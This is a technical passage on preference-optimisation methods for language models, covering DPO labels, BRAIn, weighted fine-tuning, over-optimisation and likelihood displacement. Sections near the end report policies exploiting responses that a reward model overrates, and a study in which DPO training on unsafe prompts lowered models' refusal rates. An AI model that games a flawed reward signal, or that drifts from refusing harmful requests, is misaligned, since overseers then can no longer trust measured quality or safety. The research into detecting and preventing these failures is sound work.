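The two best candidates in the eight-candidate pool score 2.0 and 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first wins 62% of comparisons, because σ(0.5) = 0.62. A pipeline can put that percentage into the loss, which is called a soft label, or it can name the higher-scoring response the winner every time, which is a hard label. Let p be the probability that the label gives to y₁ winning, and Δ the log-ratio of y₁ minus the log-ratio of y₂. The loss on the pair is

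$$-p\log\sigma(\gamma\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\gamma\Delta).$$

Its derivative with respect to Δ is γ(σ(γΔ) − p), which is zero when

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the soft label, the log-odds on the right are 0.5, the difference between the scores. At γ = β = 0.5, the optimal gap is therefore 1, so the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is 2.7 times what it was under the reference policy. The target policy increases the ratio by the same factor, since exp(0.5/0.5) is also 2.7. For the hard label, p is 1 no matter how slightly the first response is better, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite gap is optimal.

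The reward determines both the weights that select the pairs and the labels, but soft labels keep it from being counted twice, because the optimal gap depends only on the label and γ, not on how often the pair appears in the data. With imitation, the reward can be counted twice. Fine-tuning on responses drawn by weight already approximates the target policy, so weighting those responses again would lead to π_ref·exp(2r/β). The reward is also counted twice if one fine-tunes on weighted draws and then uses the resulting model as the reference in the DPO loss.

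Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues prove the result for hard labels in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), assuming that no response appears in two pairs and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every global minimiser of the loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, whatever the loss coefficient, though the coefficient can slow the approach to that solution. RSO's random pairing produces such separate pairs. Connecting the pairs, as a tournament does, wouldn't keep the gaps finite if a single scoring function supplies all the labels, because its scores put the responses in one consistent order. A policy whose gaps follow that order can always lower the loss on every pair by widening them all. Human labels sometimes contradict one another, which can keep the gaps finite.

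Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, add that with one hard label per pair, the minimiser doesn't depend on the reference policy. Trained models still resemble their reference policy, partly because they start from it and training stops early.

### What β and γ do separately

The formula for the optimal gap also shows what happens when β and γ differ, or when the labels have their own temperature.

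| Probability that y₁ beats y₂ in the label | Loss coefficient | Policy at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| σ(r₁ − r₂) | β | π_ref·exp(r/β), the target policy |
| σ(r₁ − r₂) | γ | π_ref·exp(r/γ) |
| σ((r₁ − r₂)/β) | 1 | π_ref·exp(r/β), the target policy |
| σ((r₁ − r₂)/β) | β | π_ref·exp(r/β²) |
| 1 for the higher score | any | none at a finite gap |

The fourth row is an easy mistake to make because the SNIS weights look like soft labels. At β = 0.5, the top two candidates have weights of 0.632 and 0.233, or 73% and 27% after rescaling. These percentages already include the division by β, so they require a coefficient of 1. Using them with γ = 0.5 would give the target policy a temperature of 0.25, making it far more aggressive than intended.

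With soft labels and the γ of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used for RSO, the optimal gap for the example pair would be 10 nats, which changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of 22,000. With hard labels there is no optimal gap, and γ instead determines how wide the gap can grow before the pair stops influencing training. A pair's influence falls to a tenth of its initial strength when γΔ reaches about 2.9, which corresponds to a gap of 5.9 nats at γ = 0.5 and 59 nats at γ = 0.05.

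So a smaller γ allows the policy to move further from the reference policy with either kind of label. γ also multiplies the gradient, but Adam and similar optimisers largely cancel the gradient's overall scale.

With soft labels, γ behaves like the regularisation strength in the original objective. Hu and colleagues prove that when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the policy that minimises the loss shifts from always choosing the single best response to matching the reference policy as the regularisation coefficient goes from very small to very large. They confirmed this with three possible responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a coefficient of 0.00001, DPO put all its probability on the first response.

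Hu and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they want the policy to write responses in proportion to their win rates. They also prove that if DPO improves a policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it makes the policy worse, by their standard, on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal. For example, suppose the reference policy already writes two responses in the ratio 62 to 38, matching their win rates. At β = 1, the target policy multiplies the odds by another 1.65, which gives 73 to 27. The losses they propose avoid this, and 2.8-billion-parameter models trained with them won more often than those trained with DPO in GPT-4's comparisons. But their objection is to the KL-regularised objective itself, which PPO shares. Someone who wants higher reward, rather than a policy that matches human preference frequencies, has no reason to object to the shift from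 62 to 73.

### Soft labels, reward regression and offsets

Soft labels require the smallest change to the method because the scores are already saved. At the start of training, the example pair has a gradient weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, and the pair of the best and worst candidates has a weight of 0.47. Pairs with similar scores therefore have less influence, and a pair stops contributing to the gradient once the model's preference matches its soft label.

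The loss should use the probability that the first response wins, say 62%, rather than a label drawn at random with that probability. The average loss is the same either way, but a single draw gives each pair a hard label, and a large model can fit those labels individually.

Soft labels require scores that are calibrated as well as correctly ordered. Grouping held-out human comparisons by score gap tests the calibration. If the higher-scoring response wins 70% of the comparisons with a gap of 2, where the formula predicts 88%, dividing all scores by about 2.4 corrects the prediction. This division also flattens the SNIS weights, so β has to shrink by the same factor to keep the selection of pairs unchanged.

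A second remedy drops the probabilities and fits the rewards directly. Fisch and colleagues call it reward-model distillation, and its loss is

$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\,\Delta\Big)^2.$$

The order of the two responses doesn't affect the loss, so neither has to be labelled the winner. The loss is zero when the gap in implicit reward equals the gap in score, which is the same condition that soft labels impose with γ = β. Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser is the target policy if the pairs can contain every possible response and all rewards are finite. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward could also come from a unit test or a classifier.

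Regression and soft labels have the same optimum but correct errors at different speeds. Suppose the policy underestimates two reward gaps by one point each, estimating a true gap of 0.5 as −0.5 and a true gap of 3.5 as 2.5. With soft labels, the gradient with respect to the estimated gap is about five times as large for the first pair as for the second, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. With regression, the two gradients are equal, which should help with the widely spaced pairs that one weighted and one uniform draw produce. But if the reward model gives a garbled response a score of −15, pairs with that response can dominate the squared-error gradient, so clipping the scores first is sensible.

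Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. They reused the pairs that the reward model was trained on, so these results don't involve a sampled pool. Their strongest results came from a version that uses several reward models and maximises the improvement over the reference policy according to whichever model scores it lowest. They show that the solution is whichever of the reward models' target policies is closest to the reference policy. The set of reward models has to be chosen with care, because a very large one will contain some model that penalises any change.

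The third remedy keeps the hard labels but requires a wider margin where the difference in quality is larger. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\Delta-\alpha f(r_w-r_l)\big).$$

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset. Setting α = 0 gives plain DPO. The justification for the offset is that the Bradley-Terry model is known to give the probability that one reward exceeds another after adding independent Gumbel noise to both. With the offset, the expression gives the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward exceeds the rejected response's by at least the offset.

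Amini and colleagues mostly use α = 1 and the logarithm for f. For a score difference d, the loss then simplifies to log(1 + d·exp(−γΔ)), so the difference acts as a multiplier. At the start of training, the strength of the pull is 0.33 for the pair with a difference of 0.5 and 0.78 for the pair with a difference of 3.5. The logarithm of 0.5 is negative, so for close pairs the offset makes the requirement weaker than in plain DPO. The multiplier doesn't create a finite optimum, so each pair still pulls towards an infinite gap.

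Two of Amini and colleagues' experiments resemble the method, because the SFT model generated both responses in each pair and a classifier scored them. In one, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. For each of three dataset sizes, they varied the loss coefficient and recorded which runs gave the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the SFT model. DPO with an offset produced all of these runs at 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and two-thirds of them at 7,500. In the other experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset version nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO came closer to the offset version.

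The choice of f mattered too. In the film-review task, reaching an average reward of about 0.8 required a divergence of 0.4 nats with the logarithm and about 1 nat with the raw difference. The results on summarisation were weaker. Across five decoding temperatures, the offset version beat DPO in 48% to 62% of comparisons, which used only 100 prompts.

### Fine-tuning on the weighted candidates

The weighted pool approximates the target policy, so one could skip the pairs and fine-tune on all candidates in proportion to their weights, minimising −Σ w̄ᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | x). This loss estimates KL(π* ‖ π_θ) up to a constant, and with an unlimited number of large pools, its minimiser is the target policy.

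Every weight is positive, so training pushes up the probability of even the worst of the eight candidates. This would do no harm with unlimited samples, because probabilities sum to one and the stronger push on good responses would make poor ones less likely, but eight samples are too few for that to happen reliably. Each weight equals 1/8 plus a remainder. The 1/8 terms train the model to imitate its own eight responses regardless of quality, which only adds noise. The remainders carry all the information about reward, and they are negative for poor responses.

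### BRAIn: subtracting the current policy's weights

Pandey and colleagues build their algorithm, BRAIn, on this observation. It gives each candidate two normalised weights. The first is the SNIS weight w̄ᵢ for the target policy. The second is the SNIS weight for the policy in training,

$$\bar v_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)/q(y_j\mid x)},$$

where q is the proposal. Each step moves the policy along

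$$\sum_{i=1}^n(\bar w_i-\bar v_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The subtracted part is called a baseline. Its true value is zero, because the average of ∇log π_θ over the policy's own responses is the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always one. Estimating the baseline from the same candidates as the first part cancels much of the noise that the two parts share.

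At the start, the policy equals the proposal and every v̄ᵢ is 1/n. The table shows the differences for the eight-candidate pool.

| Score | Weighted fine-tuning, β = 0.5 | BRAIn's first step, β = 0.5 | BRAIn's first step, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.632 | +0.507 | +0.276 |
| 1.5 | 0.233 | +0.108 | +0.118 |
| 1.0 | 0.086 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | −0.094 | −0.036 |
| 0.0 | 0.012 | −0.113 | −0.071 |
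| −0.5 | 0.004 | −0.121 | −0.092 |
| −1.0 | 0.002 | −0.123 | −0.105 |
| −1.5 | 0.001 | −0.124 | −0.113 |

The second-best candidate's probability rises, as it should, whereas training on pairs of two weighted draws initially lowers it. The coefficients also change during training. If the policy overshoots and gives the best candidate 90% of the policy weight, that candidate's coefficient at β = 0.5 becomes 0.63 − 0.90 = −0.27, and the next step reduces its weight.

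This update is the gradient of a proper loss, the KL divergence between the two sets of weights, averaged over pools:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n\bar w_i\log\frac{\bar w_i}{\bar v_i}\right].$$

Only log v̄ᵢ depends on the policy. Its gradient is ∇log π_θ(yᵢ) minus the v̄-weighted average of ∇log π_θ over the pool. The w̄ᵢ sum to one, so multiplying by w̄ᵢ and summing over i leaves that average unchanged and gives the update.

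Pandey and colleagues also prove that the target policy is the only minimum. A policy that differs from the target policy must give some response too little probability and some other response too much. In a pool with one copy of the first and n − 1 copies of the second, the first response has a larger share of the target weights than of the policy weights, so the pool contributes a positive divergence. The proposal produces such a pool with positive probability, so the average divergence can't be zero.

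The proof holds only if the pools are drawn from the whole range of possible responses. On one fixed pool, the loss reaches zero once the candidates' probabilities have the right ratios to one another, so, as with DPO, the loss doesn't determine the pool's total probability.

### DPO as the two-candidate case

DPO on unweighted sampled pairs is BRAIn with two candidates and hard weights. To prove it, draw two candidates from the reference policy, so that q = π_ref, and write ℓ(y) for log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The first policy weight is

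$$\bar v_1=\frac{e^{\ell(y_1)}}{e^{\ell(y_1)}+e^{\ell(y_2)}}=\sigma\big(\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)\big).$$

Suppose y₁ has the higher score. The target weights are a softmax of r/β, and replacing the softmax with an argmax gives the whole weight to the winner, so w̄₁ = 1 and w̄₂ = 0. The second term of the divergence vanishes, and the first becomes

$$-\log\bar v_1=-\log\sigma\big(\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)\big),$$

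which is the DPO loss with γ = 1. Averaging over pairs from the reference policy completes the proof. For other values of γ, one raises the ratios π_θ/π_ref to the power γ before normalising them.

Keeping the softmax instead gives w̄₁ = σ((r₁ − r₂)/β), and the loss equals soft-label DPO with γ = 1, minus a constant. The argmax is the limit of the softmax as β goes to zero, which also shows why hard labels have no finite optimum.

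Splitting 32 candidates into 16 pairs compares each response with only one other, while BRAIn fits the relative probabilities of all 32 together. Selecting a group's members by weight wouldn't count the reward twice either, as long as w̄ and v̄ contain the same q, because the divergence is zero for every group once the policy has the right ratios.

### The AnthropicHH ablation

Pandey and colleagues changed DPO into BRAIn one step at a time, using the same model and judges as in their AnthropicHH comparison with RSO. The table again gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

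| Training | Training reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, 16 pairs | 87.4 ± 0.9% | 66.7 ± 1.3% |
| Soft labels, 16 pairs | 89.2 ± 0.9% | 69.3 ± 1.3% |
| Soft weights, one group of 32 | 93.3 ± 0.7% | 73.9 ± 1.2% |
| The same, with refreshed candidates (BRAIn) | 95.4 ± 0.6% | 74.4 ± 1.2% |

The first three rows draw all candidates from the reference policy, so they are offline, like the method. With the independent LLM judge, soft labels added about two and a half points and grouping added more than four. Refreshing the candidates raised the result by two points under the reward model used in training, but barely changed it under the LLM judge. So the offline version with groups achieved nearly all of the improvement measured with the LLM judge.

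These 2024 results come from one dataset and a model that is small by current standards. The intervals reflect the number of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the group loss from that of using more comparisons, which training on all 496 possible pairs with soft labels would have done. In another test, BRAIn's win rate rose with the number of candidates up to 8 and then levelled off, so using all 32 may not be necessary.

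Removing the baseline had a much larger effect. It reduces the method to weighted fine-tuning, and the win rate judged by the training reward model fell from 95.4% to 58.3%, and from 95.2% to 61.1% on TL;DR. Using a baseline without self-normalisation was hardly better, at 59.1% and 61.4%, so subtracting the baseline only helps if both sets of weights are normalised over the same candidates.

Some of the 37 points on AnthropicHH could come from BRAIn training towards a more extreme policy than weighted fine-tuning does, and not from its lower noise. If the token-averaged log-probabilities mentioned earlier enter the policy weights, then for responses of T tokens, the update stops only when the log-ratio gap is T times the target policy's, which has the same effect as a loss coefficient of 1/T, or 0.01 for 100 tokens. Weighted fine-tuning has no such coefficient and still leads towards the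 target policy at β = 1, which may be only a modest improvement on the SFT model.

### The case for positive weights only

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, argue for the opposite choice. Their method, VAR, derives the weighted fine-tuning loss from the target policy, much as above, and keeps it because all the weights are positive. If a response has a fixed negative weight, training can lower the loss without limit by pushing that response's probability towards zero. They attribute DPO's instability to negative weights.

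The argument is correct for fixed negative weights. It applies only partly to hard-label DPO, where the loss can't fall below zero but rejected responses can still lose almost all their probability. It doesn't apply to BRAIn, because a response's policy weight falls along with its probability, and the coefficient w̄ᵢ − v̄ᵢ turns positive again before the probability reaches zero.

VAR did better than DPO in the experiments, especially when training started from a model without SFT. After training on about 8,500 examples, the pre-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an average reward of 62.1 with VAR and 59.5 with DPO. When training started from an SFT model, the scores were 68.3 and 68.0, too close to distinguish the methods. For Qwen2.5-32B, which Du and colleagues trained with 4-bit weights, VAR raised the score from 37.3 to 48.7, while DPO lowered it. DPO's validation reward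 also tended to start falling early in training, while VAR's rose and then levelled off. These scores came from the same reward model that supplied VAR's weights, but GPT-4's comparisons mostly agreed with them.

The comparison was with hard-label DPO on an existing preference dataset, so it doesn't show how VAR would do against soft labels or against pairs from the reference policy. VAR's weights also differ from SNIS weights because VAR estimates each prompt's normalising constant from the responses to other prompts in the batch, weighting each one by its probability under the reference policy. These probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude for long responses, so the formula as written would often give weights close to zero or one that depend more on the length of the responses than on their reward.

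Du and colleagues also trained VAR on only the best-rated of four responses to each prompt and tested it on general benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 68.4, against 57.4 for DPO. This result doesn't contradict the ablation by Pandey and colleagues, who note that positive weights do no harm when all the samples have high reward. A pool drawn straight from the reference policy contains many poor responses, so anyone fine-tuning on it with positive weights should at least filter those out first.

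## How the training goes wrong and how to detect it

During DPO training on importance-sampled pairs, the loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse. The cause may be the reward model, the loss itself or the candidate pool. None of the experiments in this section used SNIS weights to select pairs. The closest one used DPO on pairs the model had written. Most of the others used existing preference datasets or only selected text at generation time.

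### Responses that the reward model overrates

A reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error, and the SNIS weight exponentiates both. Suppose the top candidate in the eight-candidate pool is actually poor, with a true quality of −1 instead of its score of 2.0, and the other seven scores are correct.

| | No weighting | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
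| Weighted mean score | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Weighted mean true quality | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.19 | −0.98 |

As β shrinks, the mean score keeps rising, but true quality peaks somewhere between β = 2 and β = 1, then falls below its unweighted level. The reward model's error also affects both the sampling and the labeling of pairs. At β = 0.5, 86% of the pairs from two weighted draws contain the overrated response, compared with 25% of unweighted pairs, and hard labels from the same reward model mark it as preferred in every pair that contains it.

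Aminian and colleagues analyse this problem for a single response drawn from a pool. They bound the regret, meaning the gap in true reward between the best possible response and the one selected. With β as the sampling temperature, their bound for soft best-of-n, which draws one candidate by its SNIS weight, is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\Big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_{r}}\Big)+2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\tfrac{C_{\hat r}-1}{n}\Big)}+\beta\log C_{r}.$$

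Rewards lie between 0 and R. C_r is one divided by the reference policy's probability of generating a response with the highest true reward, and C_r̂ is one divided by its probability of generating a response that the reward model scores highest. The middle term shrinks as the pool of candidates grows. The last term accounts for not always choosing the top candidate, and it disappears for ordinary best-of-n, where β is zero.

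The first term contains the reward model's error:

$$\varepsilon_\beta=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{(r-\hat r)^2}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

For large β, ε is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses. As β goes to zero, ε approaches the largest squared error on any response, however rare. If the reward model is off by 0.1 on almost every response but by 1 on one in a thousand, the square root of ε is 0.11 at β = 1, 0.56 at β = 0.1 and 1 for best-of-n. A larger pool doesn't reduce this term.

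Some intermediate β can therefore give a smaller upper bound on regret than best-of-n, if it reduces the error term by more than smoothing adds to the bound. But this compares upper bounds, not actual regrets, and the bounds are loose. If the best responses have a reference probability of 1% and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the middle term alone is about 1.4 for a pool of 64, although the regret can't exceed 1. The formula explains why a small β is risky, but one couldn't use it to choose a value.

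Aminian and colleagues also tested selection with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, one strong and one weak reward model, and an LLM judge as a proxy for true quality. With the weak reward model, best-of-n responses got worse when n became large, and soft selection reduced this decline. They didn't train a policy on the selected responses.

You can sometimes detect this failure before training by scoring the pools with a second reward model, keeping the importance weights from the first, and computing the weighted mean of the second model's scores for several values of β. If that mean stops rising as β decreases while the first model's mean keeps rising, β is probably too small. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may share errors, though, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

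### Over-optimisation in the DPO step

A policy can also deteriorate when the labels are right. Over-optimisation means that the policy keeps moving away from the reference policy while its quality stops improving or falls. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace it to the way DPO restrains the policy. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Near the start of training, where Δ is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

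$$-\log\sigma(\gamma\Delta)\approx\log 2-\frac{\gamma\Delta}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the gap wider, and the squared term limits it. If both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the average squared term is proportional to the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), so DPO applies the same kind of restraint as the KL penalty in PPO. In offline training, the responses come from the reference policy, and this proportionality holds only while the two policies are close. Once they diverge, part of the gradient lowers the probability of both responses, and this part grows as the current policy moves further away. The squared term also doesn't measure probability that moves to text outside the pairs.

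Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a small problem with four possible actions. When the regularisation coefficient was large, the gradients of the squared term and of the KL divergence pointed in nearly the same direction. When it was small, the optimal policy was far from the reference policy, and the two gradients pointed in different directions and could oppose each other.

#### Correcting for the policy's drift

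The remedy, IS-DAAs (importance sampling for direct alignment algorithms, the family that includes DPO), multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right).$$

The product reweights pairs from the reference policy as if they came from the current policy, and the cap ε stops a few pairs with very large ratios from dominating the update. The paper prints "max" in this formula, but its description of clipping requires the minimum. Code should also treat w as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making both responses improbable.

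The IS-DAAs weight and the SNIS weight both come from importance sampling, but they serve different purposes. SNIS weights depend on the reward and stay fixed throughout training. They reweight responses from the reference policy to approximate samples from the target policy. The IS-DAAs weight has no reward term, and it changes at every step because it reweights the data to approximate samples from the current policy.

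The weight w doesn't combine simply with SNIS selection, because its formula assumes pairs sampled from the reference policy without reweighting. If both responses are drawn by SNIS weight, multiplying by w makes the effective distribution of each response proportional to π_θ·exp(r/β), which is the current policy tilted by reward. Recovering the current policy would require another factor of exp(−r/β) for each response, which would cancel the SNIS selection.

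Nguyen and colleagues tested the correction with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TL;DR summaries. A larger "golden" reward model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a mismatch between the labels and the judge can't explain a falling win rate. At γ = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as the model diverged further from the reference policy. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses, or a length penalty, didn't prevent this. The corrected version, IS-DPO, kept its win rate while staying much closer to the reference policy. At γ = 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and performed better. The best cap in their ablation was log ε = 1, which lets a pair count at most 2.7 times as much as at the start, and gave a win rate of about 92%.

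The correction seems to work largely by effectively removing pairs from training. If a preferred response loses 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses 10, w falls to exp(−12), about 0.000006, so the pair has almost no further influence. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed, and they compare the effect to early stopping.

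Results on dialogue and instruction following were less decisive. The first two columns show win rates on AnthropicHH against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Training | AnthropicHH, reward model | AnthropicHH, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a fine-tuning loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% |
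| χ-PO, with a stronger divergence penalty | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% |

The GPT-4 evaluation used only 256 prompts, so sampling error alone is almost three points, about as large as IS-DPO's lead over DPO. The evidence for the correction is strongest when γ is very small, which matters here because RSO's γ of 0.05 was also low. An easier precaution is to save checkpoints throughout the run, since the best one may come well before the end.

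### When the preferred response becomes less probable

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training, even though the loss decreases. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

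DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when the training data is one prompt with one-word answers. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 on average, from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

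A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that state with the word's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. In an invented example with one coordinate for agreement and one for brevity, "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1). Adding it to the hidden state lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 3, so training the model to prefer the milder refusal has made it more likely to agree.

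For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden states over all tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and a higher value predicts more displacement. To test it, they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. The order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly, and on low-scoring subsets the preferred responses became more probable. Neither the edit distance between the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted displacement. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the data.

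#### Refusals that turned into compliance

Their main experiment resembles DPO on sampled pairs without importance weights. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to unsafe prompts. A judge model preferred refusals to compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, yet the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar.

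Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares. A candidate pool offers an alternative to discarding that much data. Eight candidates form 28 possible pairs, so one can look for a sufficiently different pair for each prompt before discarding the prompt, though nobody seems to have tested this.

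Adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred response also prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. However, the loss lowered the GPT-4 win rate in Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue experiment. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and found that the loss cut its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% with plain DPO to 4.1%. The loss might do less harm if it were applied to the best of the model's own responses.

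#### How much of a fall to expect

A falling log-probability can be correct, because the target policy may assign a response a lower probability than the reference policy does. Suppose again that rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Under the target policy, a response with reward r has a log-ratio of r/β − 1/(2β²). Averaging this over pairs at β = 0.5, with the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one, gives the following changes from the reference policy.

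| How the pairs were drawn | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Two unweighted draws | −0.9 nats | −3.1 nats |
| Two weighted draws from a very large pool | +3.1 nats | +0.9 nats |

Most of what the reference policy writes is mediocre by the target's standard, so with unweighted pairs, even the better of two responses often has to become less probable as the policy approaches the target. A policy that matched the target exactly would then meet the definition of likelihood displacement. Weighted pairs contain responses that the target policy favours, so a sustained fall in the preferred response's log-probability is a warning sign there. A fall of tens of nats is suspicious with either kind of pair.

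#### Holding the pair's probability steady

Im and colleagues argue that displacement occurs because the normalising constant cancels from the DPO loss. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training teaches it to prefer B to A. If A and B both lose probability, C gains although no comparison ever favoured it. If the total for A and B stays at 0.7, C keeps its 0.3. They therefore add the penalty

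$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where the bar marks a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. They also length-normalise the DPO loss and call the result N-DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks relative to the starting model.

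| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The gain for Llama on AlpacaEval 2 is 15% in relative terms, not the "over 20%" that the paper claims. An ablation suggests that the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. With length normalisation in both runs, adding the penalty raised scores by between 0.7 and 1.9 points. The N-DPO scores in the ablation differ from those in the main comparison, by more than four points for Llama, so the two sets of results can't be combined to separate the contributions exactly.

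The penalty mainly resists large shifts, so in practice it conflicts little with weighted pairs, even though the target policy should make both responses more probable. A rise of 3 nats over 200 tokens is 0.015 nats per token, which barely affects the penalty.

In the same study, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats after DPO on Llama, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10 nats, so a few tokens accounted for much of the displacement. N-DPO reduced these extreme drops on Llama but not on Mistral, where the average change among outlier tokens went from −4.1 to −6.0. The mechanism Im and colleagues propose therefore doesn't explain all their gains.

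### Training signal on irrelevant tokens

DPO weights every token in a response equally, although a preferred answer may contain a bad sentence and a rejected one may be mostly fine. In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) try to correct this with token-level importance sampling. Their ideal dataset has equal expected reward at every token, and they reweight the tokens in real data to approximate it.

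The weights come from two additional models, π⁺, which is biased towards good responses, and π⁻, which is biased towards bad ones. For each token, TIS-DPO computes log(π⁺/π⁻) as an estimate of the token's reward, clamps it between −0.5 and 1.5, and exponentiates it. For rejected responses, it reverses the sign before exponentiating, so the most harmful tokens get the largest weights. The best version trains π⁺ with ordinary DPO and π⁻ with DPO on swapped labels, which adds two training runs before the main one. A version that needs less compute prompts one model to be harmless and then harmful.

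| LLaMA2-7B, share of responses judged safe | PKU-SafeRLHF | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| TIS-DPO, models from prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, models from fine-tuning | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, models from DPO | 96.7% | 92.6% |

Setting all weights to one brought safety on PKU-SafeRLHF back to 74.9%, close to plain DPO, so the weights matter. It is less certain that they help by finding the right tokens, because clamping gives tokens in preferred responses weights between 0.6 and 4.5 but those in rejected responses only 0.2 to 1.6. This imbalance alone pushes preferred responses up more strongly. A fair control would give all tokens in preferred responses one constant weight and all tokens in rejected responses a smaller one. Liu, Bai and colleagues tested random weights, and safety fell to 21%. But they describe these weights as random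 numbers between the clamping limits. If so, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction.

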